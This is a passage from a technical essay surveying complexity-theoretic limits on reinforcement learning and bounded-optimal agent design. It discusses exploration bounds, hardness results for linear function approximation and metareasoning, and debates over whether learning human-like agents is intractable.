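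His algorithm plans as if the next h trials of every action would all lead to the best possible next state, so a larger h makes it more optimistic. After 100 cheap repairs with 50 successes, an agent with h = 2 acts as if the chance of success were 52/102, or 0.51. An agent with h = 100 acts as if it were 150/200, or 0.75, and may keep trying a repair that isn't worth its price. As the number of trials n grows, the extra optimism shrinks like h/n, while the statistical error shrinks more slowly, like 1/√n. So an agent with a small h stops trying actions just to learn about them long before its model is accurate, and refines the model while it earns reward.

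Kawaguchi tested the algorithm on a chain of five states, where the best policy is to move to the far end but small rewards encourage the agent to stay at the start. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the algorithm did better than four earlier ones. Two of those did reasonably well only with settings that removed their guarantees.

The new guarantee is still loose. With five states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.95, ε = 0.1 and a 5 percent chance of failure, the theorem allows the agent to fall short on about four billion steps, ignoring constant factors. That figure is the same for every h up to about 1,750 because it mostly reflects the time needed to refine the model, and a smaller h lowers only the bound on deliberate exploration. The agent also solves a planning problem over all the listed states at every step, so Kawaguchi's standard accounts for limited experience but not for limited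 computing time.

### Goals that no fixed amount of experience can secure

Some goals have no sample bound of this kind. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) studies agents that must satisfy a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), such as "eventually reach the goal", in an MDP with unknown transition probabilities.

The main example has two possible environments. In both, the agent starts in a waiting state with two buttons. Pressing one moves it to the goal with probability p, pressing the other moves it to a trap with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. The environments differ only in which button can lead to the goal. An agent that knows the right button can press it until it reaches the goal, so its chance of success is 1.

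A learner that has seen no movement has no basis for choosing between the buttons, and its best guess is right half the time. To pick the right button with probability at least 1 − δ in both environments, it needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.1, this is 161 samples if p is 0.01, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The learner doesn't know p, so whatever number of samples it settles on, some value of p makes that number too small.

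Yang and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for every formula whose truth can't always be determined within a fixed number of steps. "Never enter the trap" is another such formula. "Reach the goal within 100 steps" is learnable, because after 100 steps the agent has either succeeded or failed. Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on the two-button example with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the number of samples needed for a 90 percent chance of success rose steeply as p fell.

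Discounted reward avoids the problem by making slow successes almost worthless. If p is one in a million, the discount factor is 0.9 and the goal is worth 1, even the right button is worth less than 0.00001, so a learner that only needs to be within 0.1 of optimal can press either button. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) extends the positive result to a wider class of objectives, roughly those for which a program can calculate how many steps determine the score to within any given margin.

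A designer who really cares about "eventually" has few alternatives. If she knows that no transition has a probability between 0 and 0.001, the two-button example needs only 1,609 samples by the formula above, and an earlier algorithm that Yang and colleagues describe uses such knowledge to give a general guarantee. Another earlier algorithm computes a bound on how far its policy is from optimal, but after a bad run the bound may be 1, which holds for every policy. Other researchers translate the objective into rewards with adjustable settings, but the optimal policies for those rewards match the objective only in a limit that the settings never reach.

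### Few samples and a long computation

A learner with a huge number of states has to apply what it learns in one state to others. Function approximation does this by replacing the table of values with a formula that has relatively few adjustable numbers. In the linear version, the modeller supplies d features of each state, and the learner looks for weights θ such that

V(s) = θ₁ψ₁(s) + … + θ_dψ_d(s),

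where ψ₁(s) to ψ_d(s) are the features. For three hundred machines, the features could record whether each machine works, plus a constant. The learner would then need only 301 weights for 10^90 states, provided that this formula gave the right values.

If the values of all states and actions under an optimal policy are exactly linear in known features, the number of samples a learner needs is polynomial in the number of features and does not depend on the number of states. However, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022) prove in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* that, unless NP equals RP, no randomised polynomial-time algorithm can find a policy within 1/4 of the best in this setting. This holds even if there are only two actions, transitions are deterministic and the learner may query a simulator. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomised program can solve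 in polynomial time if it may sometimes miss a "yes" but never reports a false one. Specialists expect it to be smaller than NP.

The proof starts from a version of 3SAT in which each formula has either one solution or none. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed in 1985 that this promise does not make the problem easy, unless NP equals RP. A formula with v variables becomes an MDP as follows:

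- A state consists of a setting of the variables and the number of moves made so far. At the start, every variable is false.
- The environment finds the first clause that the current setting leaves false. The agent has three actions, and each flips one of the three variables in that clause.
- The solution makes this clause true, so it must differ from the current setting in at least one of those variables. Some action therefore always brings the agent one step closer to the solution.
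- The episode ends at the solution or after H moves. The agent then receives a reward of 1 with probability (1 − (moves + distance)/(H + v))^r, where distance is the number of variables that still differ from the solution and r is a whole number that the designer chooses.

A correct flip adds one move and removes one unit of distance, so the probability in the last step is also the optimal value of every state on the way there. The distance is a linear function of the bits of the formula's solution, so the value is a polynomial of degree r in those bits. If the learner treats each product of up to r bits as one unknown weight, the value is linear in the weights, and the weights encode the solution. The learner can calculate all the features from the current setting and the number of moves.

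Rewards at the end of a failed episode depend on the distance and could reveal the solution, so the construction makes them extremely rare. With 20 variables and r = 4, there are at most 320,000 features, and a failed episode yields a reward with probability at most 2 × 10^−16. A fast learner will almost certainly never receive such a reward, so it has to reach the solution to do well. A program that solves formulas can therefore run the learner in a simulation that gives no reward for failed episodes.

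This MDP also shows how a learner can have enough data and still not know what to do. A learner with unlimited computing power could pick any setting that satisfies all the clauses it has seen so far and walk towards it. It would either find a new clause on the way or arrive at the solution. With 300 variables and 1,200 clauses, this takes at most 1,201 walks of at most 300 moves each, or about 360,000 moves. But to choose each destination, the learner has to solve a 3SAT problem with about 10^90 possible settings.

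### Which assumptions make learning fast

Researchers have since looked for the point at which linear structure begins to help. Some of their results rely on the randomised exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption than NP ≠ RP. According to this hypothesis, every randomised algorithm for 3SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. In the table, H is the horizon.

| What is linear in the known features | Other conditions | Computing time to learn a good policy |
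|---|---|---|
| optimal values | deterministic transitions, random rewards | exponential in a power of d or H, under the hypothesis |
| values of every greedy policy in a given set | simulator | not polynomial, unless P = NP |
| values of every softmax policy in a given set | simulator | exponential in a power of d, under the hypothesis |
| optimal values | deterministic transitions and rewards | polynomial |
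| values of every policy | simulator | polynomial |
| values of every policy | deterministic transitions | polynomial |
| the result of a Bellman update on any linear function | deterministic transitions | polynomial |

*Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) proved the result in the first row. In the 2022 construction, a learner that plays for long enough will collect some of the rare rewards for failed episodes. The new construction runs the search in rounds and forces the learner to flip variables in each round, which makes those rewards exponentially rare. The lower bound is roughly e raised to the fourth root of d or H, whichever is smaller. This grows slowly at first. If d and H are both 10,000, the fourth root is 10 and e^10 is only about 22,000, so the theorem does not rule out fast learning at that size.

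Making the rewards deterministic removes the difficulty. If a failed episode in the 2022 construction always gave its expected reward, instead of very rarely giving a reward of 1, the learner could determine its distance from the solution in a single visit. It could then compare the final rewards for settings that differ in one variable and work out the solution one variable at a time. According to Kane and colleagues' 2023 paper, an earlier algorithm solves every problem of this deterministic kind in time proportional to d × H.

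Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability*, ask whether learning is easier when many policies have linear values, not just the optimal one. They consider two sets of policies, both of which score each action with a weighted sum of features. Greedy policies take the action with the highest score, while softmax policies choose at random but favour higher scores. The learner only has to come within a small margin of the best policy in the set (0.05 for greedy policies). This is still hard, but it becomes easy with a simulator if every possible policy has linear values.

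Two papers from 2026 report learning algorithms that are efficient in both experience and computing time. In *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*, Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026) assume that putting any linear function into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation gives another linear function. The hard MDPs in the 2022 proof lack this property, because only their optimal values have to be linear. The transitions must also be deterministic, although the starting state and rewards may be random. If the set of actions is very large or infinite, the algorithm also needs a fast way to find the best action in a state.

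*Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) covers problems with deterministic transitions in which every policy has linear values. With d features and H steps per episode, its bound on the number of episodes in which the learner falls short by more than ε grows like d²H⁶/ε². For ten features, ten steps and ε = 0.1, this is 10^10 episodes, ignoring constants, and the computing time grows with the square of the number of episodes. The learner may do much better than its bound, but a polynomial guarantee can still be too weak to be practical.

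### Exploring without labels

Like the problems in these theorems, training a neural network is intractable in the worst case, yet it works well in practice. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, therefore ask whether learning to act is harder than learning to predict. They compare the two tasks in block MDPs, where a small hidden MDP produces complex observations, such as camera images, and each observation determines the hidden state. An agent that could decode the observations would face an ordinary small MDP.

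An agent that has to explore sees images without the labels a predictor learns from, which are numbers that depend on the hidden state. Golowich and colleagues construct block MDPs in which exploring takes more computing time than learning to predict from labelled images, by a factor that can exceed any chosen power of the problem's size.

Their proof relies on a problem from cryptography called learning parities with noise. The learner receives random strings of bits and must find a secret set of positions. Each string comes with an extra bit that indicates whether the string has an odd number of 1s at those positions, but this bit is wrong almost half the time. Golowich and colleagues assume that as the error rate approaches 50 percent, the computing time needed grows faster than any polynomial in the inverse of the gap between the error rate and 50 percent.

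In a simplified version of their construction, each image contains one such noisy clue, mixed with the hidden state. If the clue is right 51 percent of the time, it is one percentage point better than chance. A predictor can use the label to remove the effect of the hidden state, so it keeps nearly all of that advantage when the labels are accurate. An explorer has no label and has to compare two images from the same episode. The combined clue is right only 50.02 percent of the time, because the advantage shrinks from 0.01 to 2 × 0.01², or 0.0002.

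Golowich and colleagues also prove that, if certain widely used cryptographic tools are secure, an accurate predictor would not be enough for an agent that seeks reward, even if using it took no computation. The agent cannot find a useful query for the predictor, because every fixed sequence of actions leads to the same mix of hidden states, leaving the agent nothing to compare. The best policies in these environments have short descriptions, so the difficulty is in finding them.

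A good predictor does make learning easy in three special cases. In the first, the agent already has data covering the states it needs to know about. In the second, it makes a single decision per episode, so choosing at random explores everything. In the third, its actions have deterministic effects. None of these cases requires the agent to learn to recognise hidden states in order to reach new ones.

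### The states an agent actually meets

All these lower bounds apply to learners that must succeed in every environment of some class, but a particular agent acts in one environment and visits only part of it. Suppose each of three hundred machines breaks about once in a thousand steps. One repairer can easily keep up, and more than three machines will rarely be broken at once. Only about 4.5 million of the 10^90 joint states have three or fewer broken machines. If the owner starts with every machine working, she can learn to act well in those states without ever finding out what to do when 150 machines are broken.

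The owner doesn't need to know in advance which states matter, because acting takes her to them. A planner with a correct model could find the same states by simulating the factory, so this advantage comes from sampling rather than from learning itself. But if nobody knows the breakdown rates, she can find them only by learning. That fills the gap in her knowledge of the factory, but the computation may still be hard even if she needs to visit few states. In the MDP built from a formula with 300 variables, about 360,000 moves are enough to reach the solution, but the learner has to solve a series of 3SAT problems to know which moves to make.

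## Is the best bounded agent any easier to find?

Since learning does not remove the computational difficulty, a designer may give up on the optimal policy and look for the best program her machine can run. Such a program always exists, but finding it may take more computation than finding the optimal policy. Russell and Subramanian's 8-megabyte chess computer can hold any one of 2^(2^26) possible programs, a number with about 20 million digits, and nobody knows which plays best.

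A huge number of candidates does not prove that a search is hard. As with planning, a proof needs a reduction.

### When a smaller machine makes the problem harder

In the hidden-clause task, an agent sets a formula's variables to make one randomly drawn clause true. The task becomes easy if the agent can see the clause. Now suppose the agent runs on a very simple machine that stores one setting for each variable and outputs them in order, but cannot read its observations. A program for this machine is a list of settings, so finding the best program is as hard as planning for an agent that sees nothing. This planning problem is NP-hard, although the optimal policy for an agent without the machine's limits is obvious.

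Limiting the agent to a smaller machine can also make the search easier. For a POMDP with a short horizon, deciding whether any policy reaches a given value is PSPACE-complete. If the designer considers only automata with a few internal states, she can calculate the value of each one in polynomial time, so deciding whether one of them reaches the given value is in NP. With an infinite horizon and discounting, the problem is undecidable over all policies, but she could in principle evaluate every automaton of a given size. There are about 10^23 automata with ten internal states, two observations and two actions.

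Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, argues that designing the best bounded agent is intractable, and that designers rarely know which problems their agent will face. He imagines an agent, Mary, who has to predict 100 yes-or-no answers and learns the right answer after each prediction. Updating her probabilities exactly would take too much computation. Her designer could instead give her any of several standard learning algorithms, but none is clearly the best across all the subjects she might be asked about. Das thinks bounded optimality moves the burden of rationality from the agent to the designer. He still considers bounded optimality the right goal, and recommends using the best known program for the expected range of problems.

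Shlomo Zilberstein, who devised the doubling schedule with Russell, has also doubted that bounded optimality is of much practical use to designers. In a 2011 chapter on bounded rationality, he favours agents that solve problems with approximate methods and use an optimal rule to control those methods.

### Dividing time between problems

Controlling the methods optimally can be hard too. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, consider an agent that divides its thinking time among several problems and knows exactly how much each extra hour would help. In their example, a newspaper company receives its orders at midnight and has until 5 a.m. to improve the delivery routes in three cities. With five hours of computing, it can save at most 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it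 should instead spend all of them on the third city, which saves 4.

Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this problem is NP-complete by a reduction from the knapsack problem, in which each item has a weight and a value, and the question is whether some selection weighs at most C and is worth at least V. An item of weight c and value v becomes a computation that gains nothing for c steps and then gains 1 per step until it has gained v. The agent has C + V steps and wants a total gain of V. Gaining V takes V productive steps, which leaves C steps, so the agent has to choose computations whose unproductive steps total at most C.

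For example, suppose three computations have set-up times of 3, 4 and 5 steps and can gain at most 4, 5 and 6. An agent with 16 steps that wants to gain 9 can use at most 7 steps for set-up, so it must run the first two computations and skip the third.

This hardness result is weak because it depends on numbers of steps that are very large but take few digits to write. To divide 1,000 steps among 100 problems, dynamic programming needs about 50 million operations. That is little extra computation if each step is a second of computing, but if each step is a single operation, deciding how to divide the steps takes 50,000 times as long as carrying them out.

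The problem also becomes easy if every computation has diminishing returns, as Boddy and Dean assumed. Conitzer and Sandholm reply that real algorithms often have a set-up phase that doesn't improve the solution. A route planner may also stop finding better routes by rearranging two stops at a time, then find more when it starts rearranging three.

John Binder's lower bound for scheduling rules before a random deadline counts how often an algorithm has to look up the deadline's probability, so it does not depend on an assumption such as P ≠ NP. It therefore also does not apply to a designer who has a formula for the whole distribution.

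### Choosing what to examine

In Conitzer and Sandholm's second problem, the agent does not know the results of its computations in advance. Their example is a robot that can dig at one of three sites. The first site has a 1/8 chance of containing gold, worth 5. The second has a 1/2 chance of containing silver, worth 3, and the third has a 1/2 chance of containing copper, worth 2. Digging and finding nothing earns 0, and not digging earns 1. The robot has five units of time for tests. The silver test takes three units and the copper test takes two, and both are always right. The gold test takes two units and is right 14 times out of 15.

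Without any tests, the robot should dig for silver, with an expected reward of 1.5. The best plan is to test for silver first, then for gold if there is silver and for copper if there is not. This raises the expected reward to about 2.28. If the robot had to choose both tests in advance, it could expect at most 2.25. The best plan is therefore a tree, like a policy for a POMDP, and its size can grow exponentially with the number of tests.

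Conitzer and Sandholm ask only which option the agent should examine first, so that the size of the tree doesn't count as part of the difficulty. Answering this question is NP-hard even if each option has at most one test, each test has two outcomes, and the options can only be worth −1, 0 or 1. They also study an agent that chooses a limited number of tests to find out which state the world is in. That problem is PSPACE-hard in general, so choosing computations perfectly can be at least as hard as planning with hidden states.

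*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) has a more favourable result for MDPs in which an agent wants to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. The agent has a solver for the MDP and must decide when to run it and when to act. Making this decision takes at most polynomially more time than running the solver to the end, because the decision can be treated as a larger MDP in which each state combines a world state with a stage of the solver's computation. With 1,000 world states and a solver that takes a million steps, the larger MDP has up to a billion states.

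A polynomial increase of this size defeats the purpose, and the paper calls optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical". The agent also needs to know how the solver's answers will change as it runs, which it could learn only by running the solver or from experience. The paper therefore develops approximate methods.

### Settling for a nearly best program

A program that only comes close to the best may not be any easier to find. Cognitive scientists have debated a similar question about models in which people infer the most probable explanation of what they observe. Exact inference in these models is NP-hard, so their defenders often suggest that the brain approximates it. Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij replied in *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* (2011) that approximating the inference is also intractable in general. They think a modeller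 has to identify restrictions on the inputs that make the task easy, then show that the problems people actually face meet them.

The same answer applies to agent design. Lusena and colleagues' result implies that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee even one percent of the best program's value for a machine that can only play back a list of actions.

This rules out a general guarantee of getting close to the best program, but the owner can still search for one that is good enough and stop there. Suppose one repair program prevents a stoppage on 90 percent of days and another on 88 percent. About 2,000 simulated days for each would usually be enough to show which is better. The owner can keep the better one and continue searching for as long as the improvements seem worth the effort, though she will not know how much better the best program would be.

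### Learning to behave like a person

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij and colleagues argue that learning to build a human-like agent from data is intractable. They imagine an engineer who can get perfect data on what people do in different situations and may use any learning method, including methods not yet invented. She has to find a program of limited length that behaves as a person might. The program may make many mistakes, as long as it beats random guessing by a margin that does not shrink too fast as the situations become more complex.

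They prove that no method can do this in polynomial time unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm. The proof starts from a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be hard in 2022. In this problem, a source produces examples with yes-or-no labels. Either some program of limited length predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does better than chance, and the task is to find out which. A fast learning method would solve this problem, because one could run it on examples from the source and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program did clearly better than chance, a perfect program would have to exist.

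Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. Its hard examples can come from almost any source, and human behaviour may be much easier to learn than the worst of these sources. Repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely, showing that such data are hard to learn, and considering the learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. A learner whose bias suits human behaviour may succeed on human data even if it fails on Hirahara's sources.

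Guerzhoy's objection is sound, because a learner that works only on human data would not contradict the theorem. The theorem also sets such a low bar that it is difficult to apply to people. Language models already predict the next word in human writing much better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that this is a small part of human behaviour, and that their theorem is about how difficulty grows with the complexity of the situation. But they would then need evidence about how fast it grows for human behaviour. Guerzhoy's reply shows that this proof leaves open whether learning a human-like agent is easy.

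### Paying for the design once

Das also gives the best-known defence of bounded optimality against the objection that such agents are hard to design. A designer has to solve the design problem only once, whereas an agent that reasons about its own reasoning has to solve a problem of this kind for every decision.

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, gives a condition for when such an investment pays off. Suppose a program takes C steps to build, saves Δ steps on each task, and costs κ steps per task to maintain. After H tasks, it has paid for itself if

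H × (Δ − κ) > C.

If a program takes a trillion steps to build, saves a million steps per task and needs 100,000 steps of maintenance per task, it makes up for the steps spent building it after about 1.1 million tasks. It may never do so if its uses become rarer. For example, a program that helps only on tasks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on will have helped 20 times in the first million tasks but needed maintenance for all of them.

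If designing an agent takes exponential time, the computation saved by using it repeatedly is too small to make up for the search. There are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits. Even if testing each one took a single step and the best of them saved a billion steps per use, it would take about 10^21 uses to save as many steps as the search took. At a billion uses per second, that would take about 40,000 years.

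The design must also suit tasks the designer has not seen. Sunehag describes a search that tries every routine up to a given length on a set of training tasks. The search alternates each routine's steps with those of a slow method that is certain to succeed, so that it always ends. The routine it selects takes no more work in total on those tasks than the slow method alone. But as Sunehag points out, this does not guarantee that the routine will save work on future tasks.

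The best program for a given machine may fall far short of the optimal policy on some tasks, even if there is unlimited time to design it. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that if, for every input length, some program of polynomial size could quickly solve all 3SAT instances of that length, then several complexity classes that specialists believe to be different would be equal. Their theorem applies no matter how long the programs took to design.

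### Ignoring constant factors

Russell and Subramanian's looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, lets a program use a machine that is faster by a constant factor to match the best program. For some tasks, such a program is very easy to find. In 1973, Leonid Levin described a search that runs all programs side by side, gives a program of ℓ bits about 2^−ℓ of the running time, and checks each answer as it appears. If a solution always exists and is quick to check, Levin's search takes at most a constant factor longer than any other program that finds one.

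The search therefore meets the looser standard for such tasks, and designers have known about it for more than fifty years. But the constant is about 2^ℓ, where ℓ is the length of the program it is compared with. For a program of 1,000 bits, the search may take about 10^301 times as long. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with an asymptotically bounded-optimal program unless the constant were enormous, and this constant is enormous. The doubling schedule has a constant of only 4, but it requires already having a good program for each deadline.

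### Making later searches cheaper

A designer can usually draw on earlier computation, and Sunehag studies how much later work this saves, as when a chess program looks up an ending that someone has already solved. A short rule can save even more work than a table of stored answers. In one of his examples, a row of black and white cells changes at every step, and a cell becomes black if it and its right-hand neighbour had different colours, and white otherwise. Simulating 1,024 steps to find the colour of one cell takes 524,800 updates. But when the number of steps is a power of two, as 1,024 is, the answer depends on only two of the starting cells, here the cell itself and the one 1,024 places to its right.

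Someone has to discover this rule before anyone can use it, and Sunehag treats the discovery as a separate task that requires its own computation. A search that tests candidate rules by comparing their answers with a full simulation still has to do the slow computation. To stop simulating, the designer needs another reason to trust the rule, such as a proof.

Earlier results can also speed up later searches. Sunehag describes a program that looks for words in an unordered catalogue and sorts part of it each time, which makes the next search faster. If finding a comparable improvement takes w steps at first, the number of steps can fall at most w − 1 times, because it cannot go below 1. Reuse therefore helps a designer who can already complete some useful searches, but it does not help one get started if the first useful result takes 10^30 steps to find.

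### A standard and a method

Russell and Subramanian claim that bounded optimality is desirable, that designers can construct programs that provably have it, and that artificial intelligence can usefully be defined as the study of it. They expect little disagreement about the first claim and write that the third "may, or may not, stand the test of time".

The hardness results do not refute the first claim, because a program can be the best for its machine even if nobody can identify it, just as a chess position can be a win even if nobody has found the winning moves. The results do limit the second claim, which Russell and Subramanian proved only for sequences of given rules.

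This also weakens their complaint that the theory of perfect agents gave designers too little guidance. A designer who cannot find the best program could make the same complaint about bounded optimality.

Russell and Subramanian expected learning to play a large part in discovering good designs, and thought the details might be obscure. They cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who used the example of a philosophy department admitting doctoral students to argue that the best decision procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating. If so, even a designer who had the best program might be unable to explain why it was the best.

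The owner of three hundred machines can use bounded optimality to judge which of two maintenance programs is better for her computer, but it doesn't give her a way to find the programs. Some less demanding standards do come with a method for meeting them, such as Oesterheld and colleagues' auction or Kawaguchi's learning algorithm.
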